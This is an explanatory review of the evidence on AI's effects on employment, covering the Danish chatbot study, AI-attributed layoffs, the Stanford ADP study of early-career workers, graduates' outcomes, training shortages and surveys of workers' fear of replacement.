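By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, the earnings and hours of the two groups had not diverged. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among daily users and no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not grow or shrink differently from others, and their pattern of hiring and departures did not change. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as the Stanford payroll study found it had in the US, but firms that had adopted AI did not account for the decline.

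The work itself did change in Denmark. About 17% of chatbot users in workplaces that actively supported AI had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking its output, compared with 8% elsewhere. And 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. In mid-2026 generative AI was saving US workers 2.2% of their hours, which is close to the 2% fall in white-collar employment. This similarity would suggest that AI caused the fall if firms usually responded to saved hours by reducing staff, but firms in Denmark mostly did not.

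The Danish study has become a standard answer to alarm about AI. It is the best study of its kind, but one important limit is its age. The first version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, and the 2026 revision both use surveys from late 2023 and late 2024. The revision adds material on how work is changing, but it cannot show the effects of newer systems.

The other limit is the comparison group. If a firm that uses AI takes clients from one that doesn't, the second firm may cut staff because of AI without ever having used it. A firm can also hold back from hiring before it adopts anything. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) gives an example from the Federal Reserve's regular survey of business contacts, in which an IT services firm "paused hiring plans as it considered using AI instead". In the Danish study, such a firm would count as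 a non-adopter. Its missing hires would make AI look harmless, or even good for employment. (The Fed's contacts mostly described the current effect of AI on employment as limited.)

Executives elsewhere also perceive only limited effects on employment, according to a four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues that Humlum and Vestergaard compare with their own results. The survey is less precise than the Danish records, because an executive would notice if AI had replaced a tenth of the staff, but few could tell whether it had made the staff 1% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

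### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. This was 71% more than in October and the highest November figure since 2022. Employers attributed 28% of the cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). However, announced cuts for all reasons were 41% lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

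The AI figures alone look far more dramatic. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) gives 142,393 cuts attributed to AI from January to November, 160% more than a year earlier and 21% of all announced cuts. The monthly number is erratic. November's 20,992 was more than 16 times October's, and the technology did not change that much in a month. A few big companies can move the total, and some plans extend years ahead. Procter & Gamble intends to use automation to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply staff by 2030, and many of those jobs are probably not knowledge work.

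Employers' stated reasons can overstate or understate AI's role in job losses. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a useful test from Challenger and the data company Lightcast: a layoff plan citing AI should name the work that AI changes. But Challenger's count, like Goldman Sachs's, leaves out hiring that never happens, so it would not include any of the 30 missing accountants in the imaginary city.

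Announced AI layoffs would be too few to explain the decline in white-collar work, even if the reasons given for them were all true. CFi.CN puts the total since 2023 at 214,218. If every cut had permanently removed a white-collar job, the layoffs would make up about 31% of the fall in white-collar employment since April 2023 and 14% of the gap between current employment and the old trend.

Surveys of workers don't rely on employers' explanations for job losses. In Dixon's YouGov survey of 1,250 workers, about 3%, or fewer than 40 people, reported a job lost to AI. With so few cases, chance could easily have moved the result by a percentage point either way. Workers also may not know why they were dismissed, and someone who has read a lot about AI may suspect it when the cause was a lost client.

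### The forecasts so far

In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026. The labour force is roughly 170 million people, so a rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more people out of work, or 14 times the fall in white-collar employment since April 2023. The forecast did not come true within one year, but its five-year limit runs to May 2030.

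Amodei has varied the message since. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, Amodei described AI as a general substitute for human labour in a January 2026 essay. In May he said, more mildly, that people would expand the last 10% of their jobs, and in June he warned that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

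The same article describes a July 2026 assessment by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Most importantly, unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably in the following year. According to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), he did see faint signs of weak hiring among young people in jobs exposed to AI, but found them hard to separate from the effects of the post-pandemic slowdown, tighter monetary policy and remote work.

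McCrory's main finding seems to conflict with Kaymak's, since McCrory finds no extra unemployment in exposed jobs and Kaymak does. Both may be right, because McCrory defines exposure by the tasks people already use Claude to automate, and Kaymak by what AI is capable of doing. If AI were putting people out of work directly, unemployment should rise most where people use AI most. McCrory finds no such rise, which suggests that something else, such as interest rates, caused at least part of the increase Kaymak found. But employers who stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do soon could produce the same pattern. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes research of this type as inconclusive, since most of it ranks occupations by how much AI is likely to affect them and then compares their trends.

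Amodei and McCrory disagree less than the headline suggests, because McCrory describes the recent past and forecasts one year ahead, while Amodei warns about the period to 2030 and assumes much better AI. Neither can rely on a good record of earlier forecasts. Anthropic's researchers point out that economists still dispute how many jobs were lost to industrial robots and competition from Chinese imports.

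### What stronger AI could change

McCrory attributes the calm in employment to AI's uneven abilities. No occupation in the O\*NET database has people using Claude for all of its tasks, and complex work still needs someone to direct the AI and catch its mistakes. This is a good reason to expect few job losses now, but it may not hold for long.

Suppose every job consists of 20 tasks and AI can do any given task with probability p, independently of the others. The share of jobs that AI can do from start to finish is then p²⁰. This share is about 1% when p is 80%, 12% at 90%, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%. AI could therefore improve for years with hardly any jobs becoming fully automatable, and then a few more percentage points of improvement could make most jobs fully automatable.

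Actual job losses would not follow this curve exactly. If AI does 90% of everyone's work, an employer can give the remaining tasks to a few people and dismiss the rest, so losses might begin earlier. Growing demand could also delay or prevent them. Even so, there is no reason to expect job losses to rise in a straight line with AI's abilities, and the near-absence of losses so far is weak evidence of where the steep part might be.

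Still, the stability of white-collar employment so far is some evidence against an imminent collapse. McCrory estimates that the quality-adjusted output of AI systems grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. If jobs disappeared in proportion to AI output, the losses would be obvious by now. He also thinks that a few essential tasks that are hard to automate could limit the pace of displacement even as AI improves.

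Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (September 2026) models the US economy as a set of tasks to explore how much its future depends on AI's abilities and how fast firms adopt it. The paper works through three scenarios for 2030. In the modest one, AI matters about as much as the internet did. The table shows the other two, with the employment figures reported in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

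| By 2030 | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Could do half of all knowledge work, but people still do most tasks without it | Does nearly all knowledge tasks by itself |
| GDP, compared with no AI | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| White-collar employment | About 4% lower | More than 20% lower |
| Knowledge workers' pay | Roughly flat | More than 10% lower |
| Workers' share of income (about 60% today) | 56.1% | 45.2% |

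The extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself and firms that adopt it quickly. Some economists who reviewed the model thought it was better read as a thought experiment, and some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others thought the modest scenario understates what is already visible. The model also leaves out recessions and government policy. Because it does not follow individual workers, it gives only a rough idea of their losses from displacement.

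The substantial scenario is perhaps the most useful for interpreting today's data. In it, the economy grows at twice its normal rate and AI could do half of all knowledge work, yet white-collar employment falls by only about 4%. That is roughly twice the fall since April 2023, much of which AI may not have caused. Total white-collar employment could therefore look much the same for the next year or two whether or not AI is about to transform professional work.

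## Entry-level professional jobs

The slowdown in hiring is hardest on people who don't have a job yet. US employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations have mostly kept their jobs. Economists disagree about how widespread the fall is, when it began and how much of it AI caused.

### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford University study that uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose client firms employ over 26 million US workers. It first appeared in August 2025 and was revised a year later. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at any time.

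They sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, using the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Software developers and customer service staff are among the most exposed. Clerks and receptionists also score high, so many of the highly exposed jobs are not professional. Lawyers score fairly low compared with other people who could work from home. An unemployed computing graduate would therefore fit the study's findings better than David, the imaginary law graduate.

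The economists summarise what has happened since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in six facts:

1. There is no sign of AI displacing workers across the economy. Employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
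3. The gap is widening. It was 15% in July 2025.
4. It comes from weaker hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations are leaving or losing their jobs less often than they were in 2022.
5. Employment has fallen most where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Where they mainly use it to augment their work, employment is flat or rising.
6. Firms have adjusted the number of people they employ much more than base pay.

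The rise to 19% was less steep than the 13% headline figure in the study's first version makes it look. The 13% came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, and the simpler measure gives 15% for the same month.

The most direct evidence that AI is involved comes from the difference between automation and augmentation, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues drew from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations with an automation score one standard deviation higher, and the effect faded steadily with age. The augmentation score had no clear link with young workers' employment but was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. However, firms may already have been simplifying or sending abroad the tasks that people can hand over entirely to AI.

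### How large the fall is

The 19% figure compares employment in exposed occupations with what it would have been under an assumption about growth. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If exposed occupations had kept pace, 100 young workers would have become 110. Instead there were 89, and

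0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

which is 19% short. The number of young people in these jobs fell by 11%, and nearly half of the gap comes from growth in other occupations. If employment in exposed occupations would have stayed flat without AI, then AI cannot have reduced it by more than 11%.

The gap can also count the same person twice. In November 2022, exposed occupations employed about 57% of the young workers in the sample, or 570 out of every 1,000. Applying the changes since then gives about 507 workers in exposed occupations and 473 in less exposed ones, for a total of 980, a fall of only 2%. If AI had only moved 30 of the 1,000 from exposed jobs to less exposed ones, exposed employment would fall by 5%, to 540, and less exposed employment would rise by 7%, to 460. The same calculation would then give a gap of 11% even though everyone still had a job, though those 30 people may well have lost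 pay or a career they wanted.

### Explanations other than AI

Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways that could have affected hiring since 2022. To test some of these differences, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for one characteristic at a time and then for three together. The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25. The ranges are based on the study's standard errors.

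| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Higher interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation for the gap, because rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation, crediting the idea to Iscenko and Curto Millet, two Google economists who criticize the Stanford study in *Looking for the Ladder*. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap. Many of the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity uses data from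 before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so, as the economists acknowledge, it may not capture how the latest rise affected knowledge work.

The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains part of the decline, but probably not the part since ChatGPT. In 2020, employment of young people in exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 took young people's relative employment well below its 2018 and 2019 level, further than a correction of overhiring would. Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the different trends before ChatGPT are a reason not to treat the later gap as an effect of AI.

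Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms makes the gap only slightly smaller. This counts against another explanation for the gap, a 2022 US tax change that stopped firms from immediately deducting the full cost of developing software.

The argument about remote work is less settled. Remote firms may prefer to hire experienced people if novices learn less when they rarely sit beside their colleagues. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to ADP's records and still found a link with AI. They also found a gap in jobs that people can't do from home, such as those of bank tellers. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used different data, from online career profiles and job advertisements.

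Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree weakens the result most. It halves the gap, and in the sample that starts in 2021 it shrinks the gap from 19 points to 6, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If graduates have struggled because the pandemic disrupted their studies, the unadjusted figure overstates AI's effect. But if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of that effect. The Stanford economists treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. They support the larger one by noting that a gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree.

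The gap is also much smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where employment of young workers grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In ADP's records, the gap for the same period is 13.2 points. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations growing faster than others. Some of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying the size of their gap to the whole economy, and their figures are most convincing for white-collar industries.

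They also argue that interest rates would not affect the young more than others, but a slowdown in hiring tends to do so whatever its cause. Everyone aged 22 to 25 leaves that age group within four years. If firms hire 20% fewer graduates, they will eventually have about 20% fewer workers of that age without dismissing anybody, and the number of 40-year-olds will hardly change. However, employment of young workers grew by 10% in occupations less exposed to AI over the same period, so a slowdown affecting all jobs equally is not enough to explain the decline. The remaining alternative to AI is a slowdown that had other causes but mostly affected exposed occupations.

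A comparison between states also suggests that AI contributed to the decline. Employment of young people in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where its use is lowest. But this evidence is weaker than it looks if the states with heavy use also have many technology firms.

### Graduates' first jobs

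Government records avoid the problem that ADP's clients may not be typical employers. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau uses matched employer-employee records to compare industries in each state. Hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of these state-industry groups dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. Their employment there fell by 12% over the next ten quarters but stayed stable in less exposed industries. Tucker finds the same association in most sectors of the economy.

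By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but this overstates the recovery in hiring, because the rate is hires divided by employment, and employment had shrunk. An industry with 88 young workers that hires 26 people has about the same hiring rate as one with 100 that hires 30, but it hires four fewer people.

Tucker estimates that interest-rate policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment through mid-2025, but finds no evidence that it explains the sudden drop in hiring. The sudden drop is also hard to attribute to AI, because few firms could have replaced junior staff with the AI of early 2023. Employers would have had to act on what they expected AI to do later. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that makes this somewhat less plausible. Employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities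 came to believe that it could automate more white-collar work, but they did not change their hiring plans to match.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) studies graduates by university major, because job counts don't show what happens to people who fail to get a job. It scores each major by how exposed its recent graduates' usual occupations are to automation, and keeps that score fixed. A computing graduate who ends up working in a restaurant still counts as a computing graduate, whereas a study of programmers would leave her out. The paper then uses Census Bureau records of graduates' employment and earnings to show how successive classes fared.

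*Graduating into Disruption* reports that after ChatGPT's release, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13% for graduates of the most exposed tenth of majors. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022*, compares the earnings loss to that from graduating into a severe recession. About half of the graduates' loss came from lower earnings within the industries that hired them, and half from a shift into lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail.

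The shift could explain half of the earnings loss even if only a minority of computing graduates now wait tables. If their usual job paid $60,000 and a restaurant paid $30,000, a 13% loss would average $7,800 per graduate, and 13 in every 100 would have to move to account for half of it. Many of them may not stay, since the gaps shrink over time and the affected graduates change jobs more often, presumably to find something better. But employment and earnings for the most exposed group don't fully recover within the study period.

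The majors study also has a timing problem, because the most exposed graduates' earnings were already weakening before ChatGPT, as Hill (2026) points out in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*. He thinks AI is increasingly likely to be adding to graduates' difficulties, but that nobody can yet say how much. The study cannot separate the effects of AI from those of a slump in technology hiring, because both would hurt the same majors.

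### Evidence against AI as the main cause

If AI is steadily closing off graduate jobs, the class of 2026 should have had unusually high unemployment that summer. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who have left education and whose highest degree is a bachelor's. Unemployment in this group is always almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

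Unemployment among young graduates did not spike, nor did it rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. The official rate only counts people who have looked for work recently, so Fairlie and Wu also included graduates who want a job but aren't searching. Including these "sidelined unemployed" raises the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work.

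This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence against gradual harm, since the earlier summers may already include some of the damage. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment among new graduates rose 1.6 points in three years, to 5.6% in early 2026, and a rise like that can happen without any one summer standing out.

Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each broad group of occupations. People in AI-exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than others, but this advantage began to shrink in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. After the release, their risk levelled off instead of rising faster. Their risk also followed interest rates closely. AI exposure appeared to have a large effect after the release, but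 that effect almost vanished when the researchers included interest rates in their model.

New graduates often can't claim unemployment insurance, so the researchers also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT was released, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had. They were also getting fewer of the best-paid jobs, which suggests a problem for graduates in general. After the release, graduates whose courses had covered more of what AI can do, based on course descriptions from 2017 or earlier, found work slightly faster than others did. One would expect the opposite if AI had made those skills worthless.

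The decline's early start is strong evidence that something other than AI began it, but AI could still have made it worse later. The LinkedIn data on new jobs end in December 2024, before much of the widening that the Stanford study measures. The insurance records continue into 2025 but largely omit people who never got a first job. Interest rates also rose in the same period that AI began to spread, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically. Since then, rates have fallen while the gap among young workers has grown, which slightly favours the Stanford economists' view. However, Frank and colleagues cite New York Fed research in which advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates. If AI mainly replaced junior workers, advertisements for junior roles should have fallen faster.

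*Class of 2026* (2026), by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, blames a general lack of hiring. Between 2023 and 2026, monthly hires across the US economy fell from 4.1% to 3.3% of employment, a level last seen in 2013 and 2014. People are also quitting less, so fewer jobs open up. Hiring fell less than average in the industries where young graduates tend to work, and fell most in leisure and hospitality. The information sector has lost 8.5% of its jobs since 2023, but it employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

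The Economic Policy Institute also finds that unemployment has risen by similar amounts among young graduates and young people without degrees, although the graduates' occupations are far more exposed to AI. This counts against AI as the main cause of young people's difficulties. But the two groups could be struggling for different reasons. For example, graduates might be affected by weak hiring in software, and those without degrees by weak hiring in hotels and restaurants. The institute's categories are also too broad to show what is happening in particular occupations. Its "professional and related" group has grown by 3.1% since 2023, but it includes nurses as well as programmers, so growth in nursing could hide a fall in programming.

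Both a weak job market and AI may have worsened young workers' position. According to the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), fewer job openings overall account for the largest share of the decline between April 2023 and December 2025. Demand for AI-related jobs accounts for a smaller but meaningful share, particularly among new graduates.

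### How the findings fit together

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies arises because they count different people. Suppose two classes of 100 computing graduates have the following outcomes (the numbers are invented).

| First job | Class of 2022 | Class of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, at $80,000 | 60 | 45 |
| Other professional work, at $60,000 | 25 | 27 |
| Shops and restaurants, at $32,000 | 10 | 22 |
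| Unemployed | 5 | 6 |
| Average pay of those in work | $69,700 | $63,000 |

Studies could report effects of different sizes and all be correct, depending on what they measure. A study of occupations would find 25% fewer new graduates in software, while a study of majors would find that computing graduates earn 10% less. A study of unemployment would find a rise of one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish reliably from chance in a survey of 1,000 people from each class. The effect across all graduates would be even smaller, because most of them did not study computing. If highly exposed majors produce a tenth of graduates, a fall of 5 percentage points in their employment rate lowers the overall rate by only half a point.

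The effect on the whole labour force is smaller still. Fort Worth Inc. reports a Dallas Fed calculation that the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points since late 2022, even if the entire fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations had turned into unemployment.

The cause of the fall remains unsettled. Frank and colleagues date its start early, which fits the Stanford data up to November 2022, by which time exposed occupations had lost their pandemic gains. The researchers disagree about the decline after that. The Stanford economists think it suggests a lasting change that affects young workers in particular, with AI as one possible cause, while Frank and colleagues suspect interest rates and other forces already at work. Linking records of which firms use AI to records of whom they hire would help researchers decide between these explanations.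 Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish records are evidence against AI as the main cause of the early fall, but they end in 2024, before the gap in the Stanford data widened further.

### The training problem

Junior lawyers learn which clauses cause trouble through the dull work of reading hundreds of contracts. Senior lawyers can check an AI system's list of risky clauses because they once did that reading. If firms stop hiring juniors when AI takes over their tasks, fewer people will learn to do the senior work that firms still need.

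A single firm may have little reason to prevent this. Suppose a junior lawyer costs $100,000 a year and does routine work worth $90,000, so the firm loses $30,000 on her over three years of training. Once trained, she brings in $40,000 a year more than her pay, or $120,000 over the next three years, but there is a 50% chance that she leaves for a rival as soon as she qualifies. The firm can expect to get back $60,000, twice what it lost, so hiring her is worthwhile.

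Now suppose AI reduces the value of the junior lawyer's routine work to $50,000 a year. Training her costs $150,000 and the firm still expects only $60,000 back, so it stops hiring juniors. It ignores the other $60,000, which a rival would have gained on average, and the higher pay she would have earned for the rest of her career. This choice can make sense for each firm and still leave all of them short of senior lawyers.

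She could solve the problem by accepting less pay while she trains, and in this example the firm would break even at $70,000. But a graduate with student debt may be unable to live on that, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between AI exposure and young workers' starting pay. A shortage of senior lawyers would also raise their value and slowly make training more attractive. A profession with 1,000 seniors who each serve for 25 years needs 40 new ones a year. If it takes eight years to become senior and firms halve their intake today, the number of seniors stays the same for eight years and then falls by 20 a year. Current employment data therefore could not show a shortage even if firms had already made one inevitable.

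The evidence so far is about conditions that could lead to a shortage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, gained through practice and mentoring. Young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment has grown faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. This fits the idea that AI replaces what graduates know and complements what experienced workers know. After adjusting for education, however, only the result for tacit knowledge remains statistically significant.

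Pay data also suggest that experience is becoming more valuable. Dallas Express reports a Dallas Fed analysis which found that average weekly pay has risen since late 2022 by 7.5% nationally and by 16.7% in computer systems design, where employment of young workers has fallen. These averages can mislead, because average pay rises automatically when firms stop hiring their lowest-paid workers. But the analysis also found that the extra pay for experience is growing in exposed occupations. That should encourage firms to train people, unless they expect to hire staff trained elsewhere.

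The outcome could be milder. In the experiment that Frank and colleagues cite, employers who learned what AI could do expected to invest more in training. Fairlie and Wu note that AI could also reduce the expertise needed to enter an occupation, so that juniors take on harder work sooner. Experiments have found that, on well-specified tasks, AI helps inexperienced workers most. But in one of them, consultants who used AI on a task just beyond its abilities were much less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. A junior who has always relied on AI may find it hard to recognise such a task.

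No study has yet shown that AI has left a profession short of senior people. By the time a shortage could appear, AI may also do much of the senior work. Clients would then have less need for the lawyers that firms failed to train, but this would not help the people who never got a first job.

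## The fear of being replaced

Far more people fear losing their job to AI than have lost one to it. Replacement fear is job insecurity that a person attributes to AI or another machine. It consists of how likely the person thinks the loss is, how much it would harm them, and how much they worry about it.

How likely people think they are to lose their jobs can differ a great deal from how much they fear it. Suppose Carla, the imaginary lawyer who lies awake over forecasts about her profession, puts her chance of losing her job within two years at 20%. She thinks it would cost her $150,000 in pay before she found an equally good job, so her expected loss is 0.2 × $150,000, or $30,000. A partner who plans to retire in two years might also say 20%, but he would lose much less and may not worry at all. Before her dismissal, Anna, who disliked the work, might have said 80% and looked forward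 to the severance pay. A survey that measured only probability would rank Anna as the most afraid of the three.

Job insecurity can also be quantitative, the perceived threat of losing the job itself, or qualitative, the perceived threat of losing features of it that the worker values, such as skilled tasks or the prospect of promotion. Before his firm brought in drafting software, Ben could have been certain of keeping his job and still have dreaded what it would become. *Algorithmic anxiety* (2026), an analysis of 1,454 comments from a Reddit discussion about losing work to AI, found both kinds. People wrote about dismissal, devalued expertise and eroded identities. The comments can't be used to estimate how common either fear is, because people chose to join the discussion. Their sentiment is also hard to measure, as one program classed 52% of it as positive and another classed 51% of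 it as negative.

People can dislike AI, or resent who benefits from it, without fearing that it will replace them. EMSNow's *What Do 81,000 AI Users Actually Worry About?* reports that Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. Their most common concern was unreliable output (26.7%), ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%). In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by Ipsos and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, 51% of US workers said that AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives. A lawyer can share that view, and be tired of correcting invented citations, while feeling secure in her job.

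### How many people are afraid

Estimates of how many Americans fear being replaced range from 3% to more than 70%, mostly because pollsters ask different questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about jobs nationwide, while the Ipsos poll in Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) asked about people's own households. The American Psychological Association asks workers about their job duties in an online survey, and CFA Institute (2025) reports the 2024 result. *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (Lin and Parker, 2025) reports what workers expect for their own opportunities. The polls also cover different periods. Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job*, a poll of 1,000 adults, has the shortest, at one year, while Gallup asks employees how likely they think it is that their job will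 disappear within five years.

| Belief or worry | Who answered | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | Adults, June 2026 | 63% to 74%, depending on age | Pew Research Center |
| Worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | Adults, June 2026 | 53% | Reuters |
| Worried that AI will eventually make some or all of their duties obsolete | Workers, 2024 | About 40% | CFA Institute |
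| AI will mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run | Workers, published February 2025 | About a third | Lin and Parker |
| Somewhat or very concerned about AI taking their job in 2026 | Adults, around New Year 2026 | 23% | Verasight |
| AI or automation is somewhat or very likely to eliminate their job within five years | Employees, early 2026 | 18% | Gallup |

Retired people can answer Pew's question even though they have no job to lose. The household question also gives a high figure partly because it covers more than one job. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults, reported by TechSpot, 30% feared that their own job might become obsolete. If 30% of workers had this fear, and partners' fears were unrelated, 51% of two-earner couples (1 − 0.7²) would include at least one person who was afraid.

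The psychologists' question mixes quantitative and qualitative insecurity, since Ben and Carla would both say yes to it. So would someone who expects to lose one tedious duty out of ten. Verasight's figure is low partly because 28% of those who answered don't work. Among those who do, about 32% were concerned and 10% very concerned. Answer categories also affect the results. *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (Axios, 2026) covers a HarrisX poll in which 52% of workers earning under $50,000 were "fearful or unclear" about how AI could affect their jobs. That category combines people who are frightened with people who don't know.

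Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked US workers for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job to generative AI in the next two years. The average answer was 20% overall, 25% among people who use AI at work and 18% among those who don't. The project surveyed about 25,000 people between December 2024 and March 2026, but only the last wave included this question for everyone, so the data can't yet show a trend for workers as a whole.

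The average can be 20% even if most people feel fairly safe. If half of workers said 2%, a quarter said 20%, 15% said 40% and 10% said 80%, the average would be 20%. The real answers look broadly similar. Of workers who don't use AI, 53% put their chance below 5%, as did 40% of those who do. Only 10% of AI users put it above 50%.

Fear is much rarer in Finland, or was in 2023. In a representative survey reported in *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026), 7.9% of Finnish employees in 2018 and 7.8% in 2023 saw a threat of technology replacing their work in the near future. The survey moved from in-person interviews to an online form between those years, which could have hidden a change. Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finland's safety net and high level of trust may keep fear low. However, a safety net mainly reduces the harm of losing a job, and the question was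 about the threat of losing it. Finnish employees also answered before AI had spread far, as 71% said their workplace didn't use it.

Evidence from poorer countries is weaker. Anthropic (2026) surveyed Claude users for its June 2026 report on AI and the economy and found more concern about job loss in lower-income countries. However, the users chose whether to take part, and women made up only 12% of those whose answers the company could link to their use of Claude.

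### AI use, managers and fear

Using AI regularly doesn't seem to ease workers' fear of being replaced. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis analysed four waves of Gallup's panel of US employees, from 2023 to early 2026. In most waves, roughly 3% to 4% of workers said that new technology, automation or AI was very likely to eliminate their job within five years. Those who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to say so as those who used it a few times a month or a year. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points.

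The working paper behind this result, Makridis's *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (2026), also counts people who said "somewhat likely", which brings the share of all workers to between 14% and 19%. Makridis estimates that frequent users are 3 to 12.9 percentage points more likely to fear being replaced, depending on what else he adjusts for.

This link is much weaker among people who feel well treated at work. It was 6.8 points smaller among workers who gave the highest rating for being treated with respect than among those who gave a lower rating. For workers who felt most strongly that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, it was 11.1 points smaller in the Gallup article and up to 9.0 points smaller in the working paper.

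Makridis found that management made little difference among infrequent users, so suppose that 15% of them fear being replaced, however their managers treat them. Suppose also that 27% of frequent users with disrespectful managers have this fear, which is a gap of 12 points. With respectful managers, the gap would be about 5 points, so about 20% of frequent users would be afraid.

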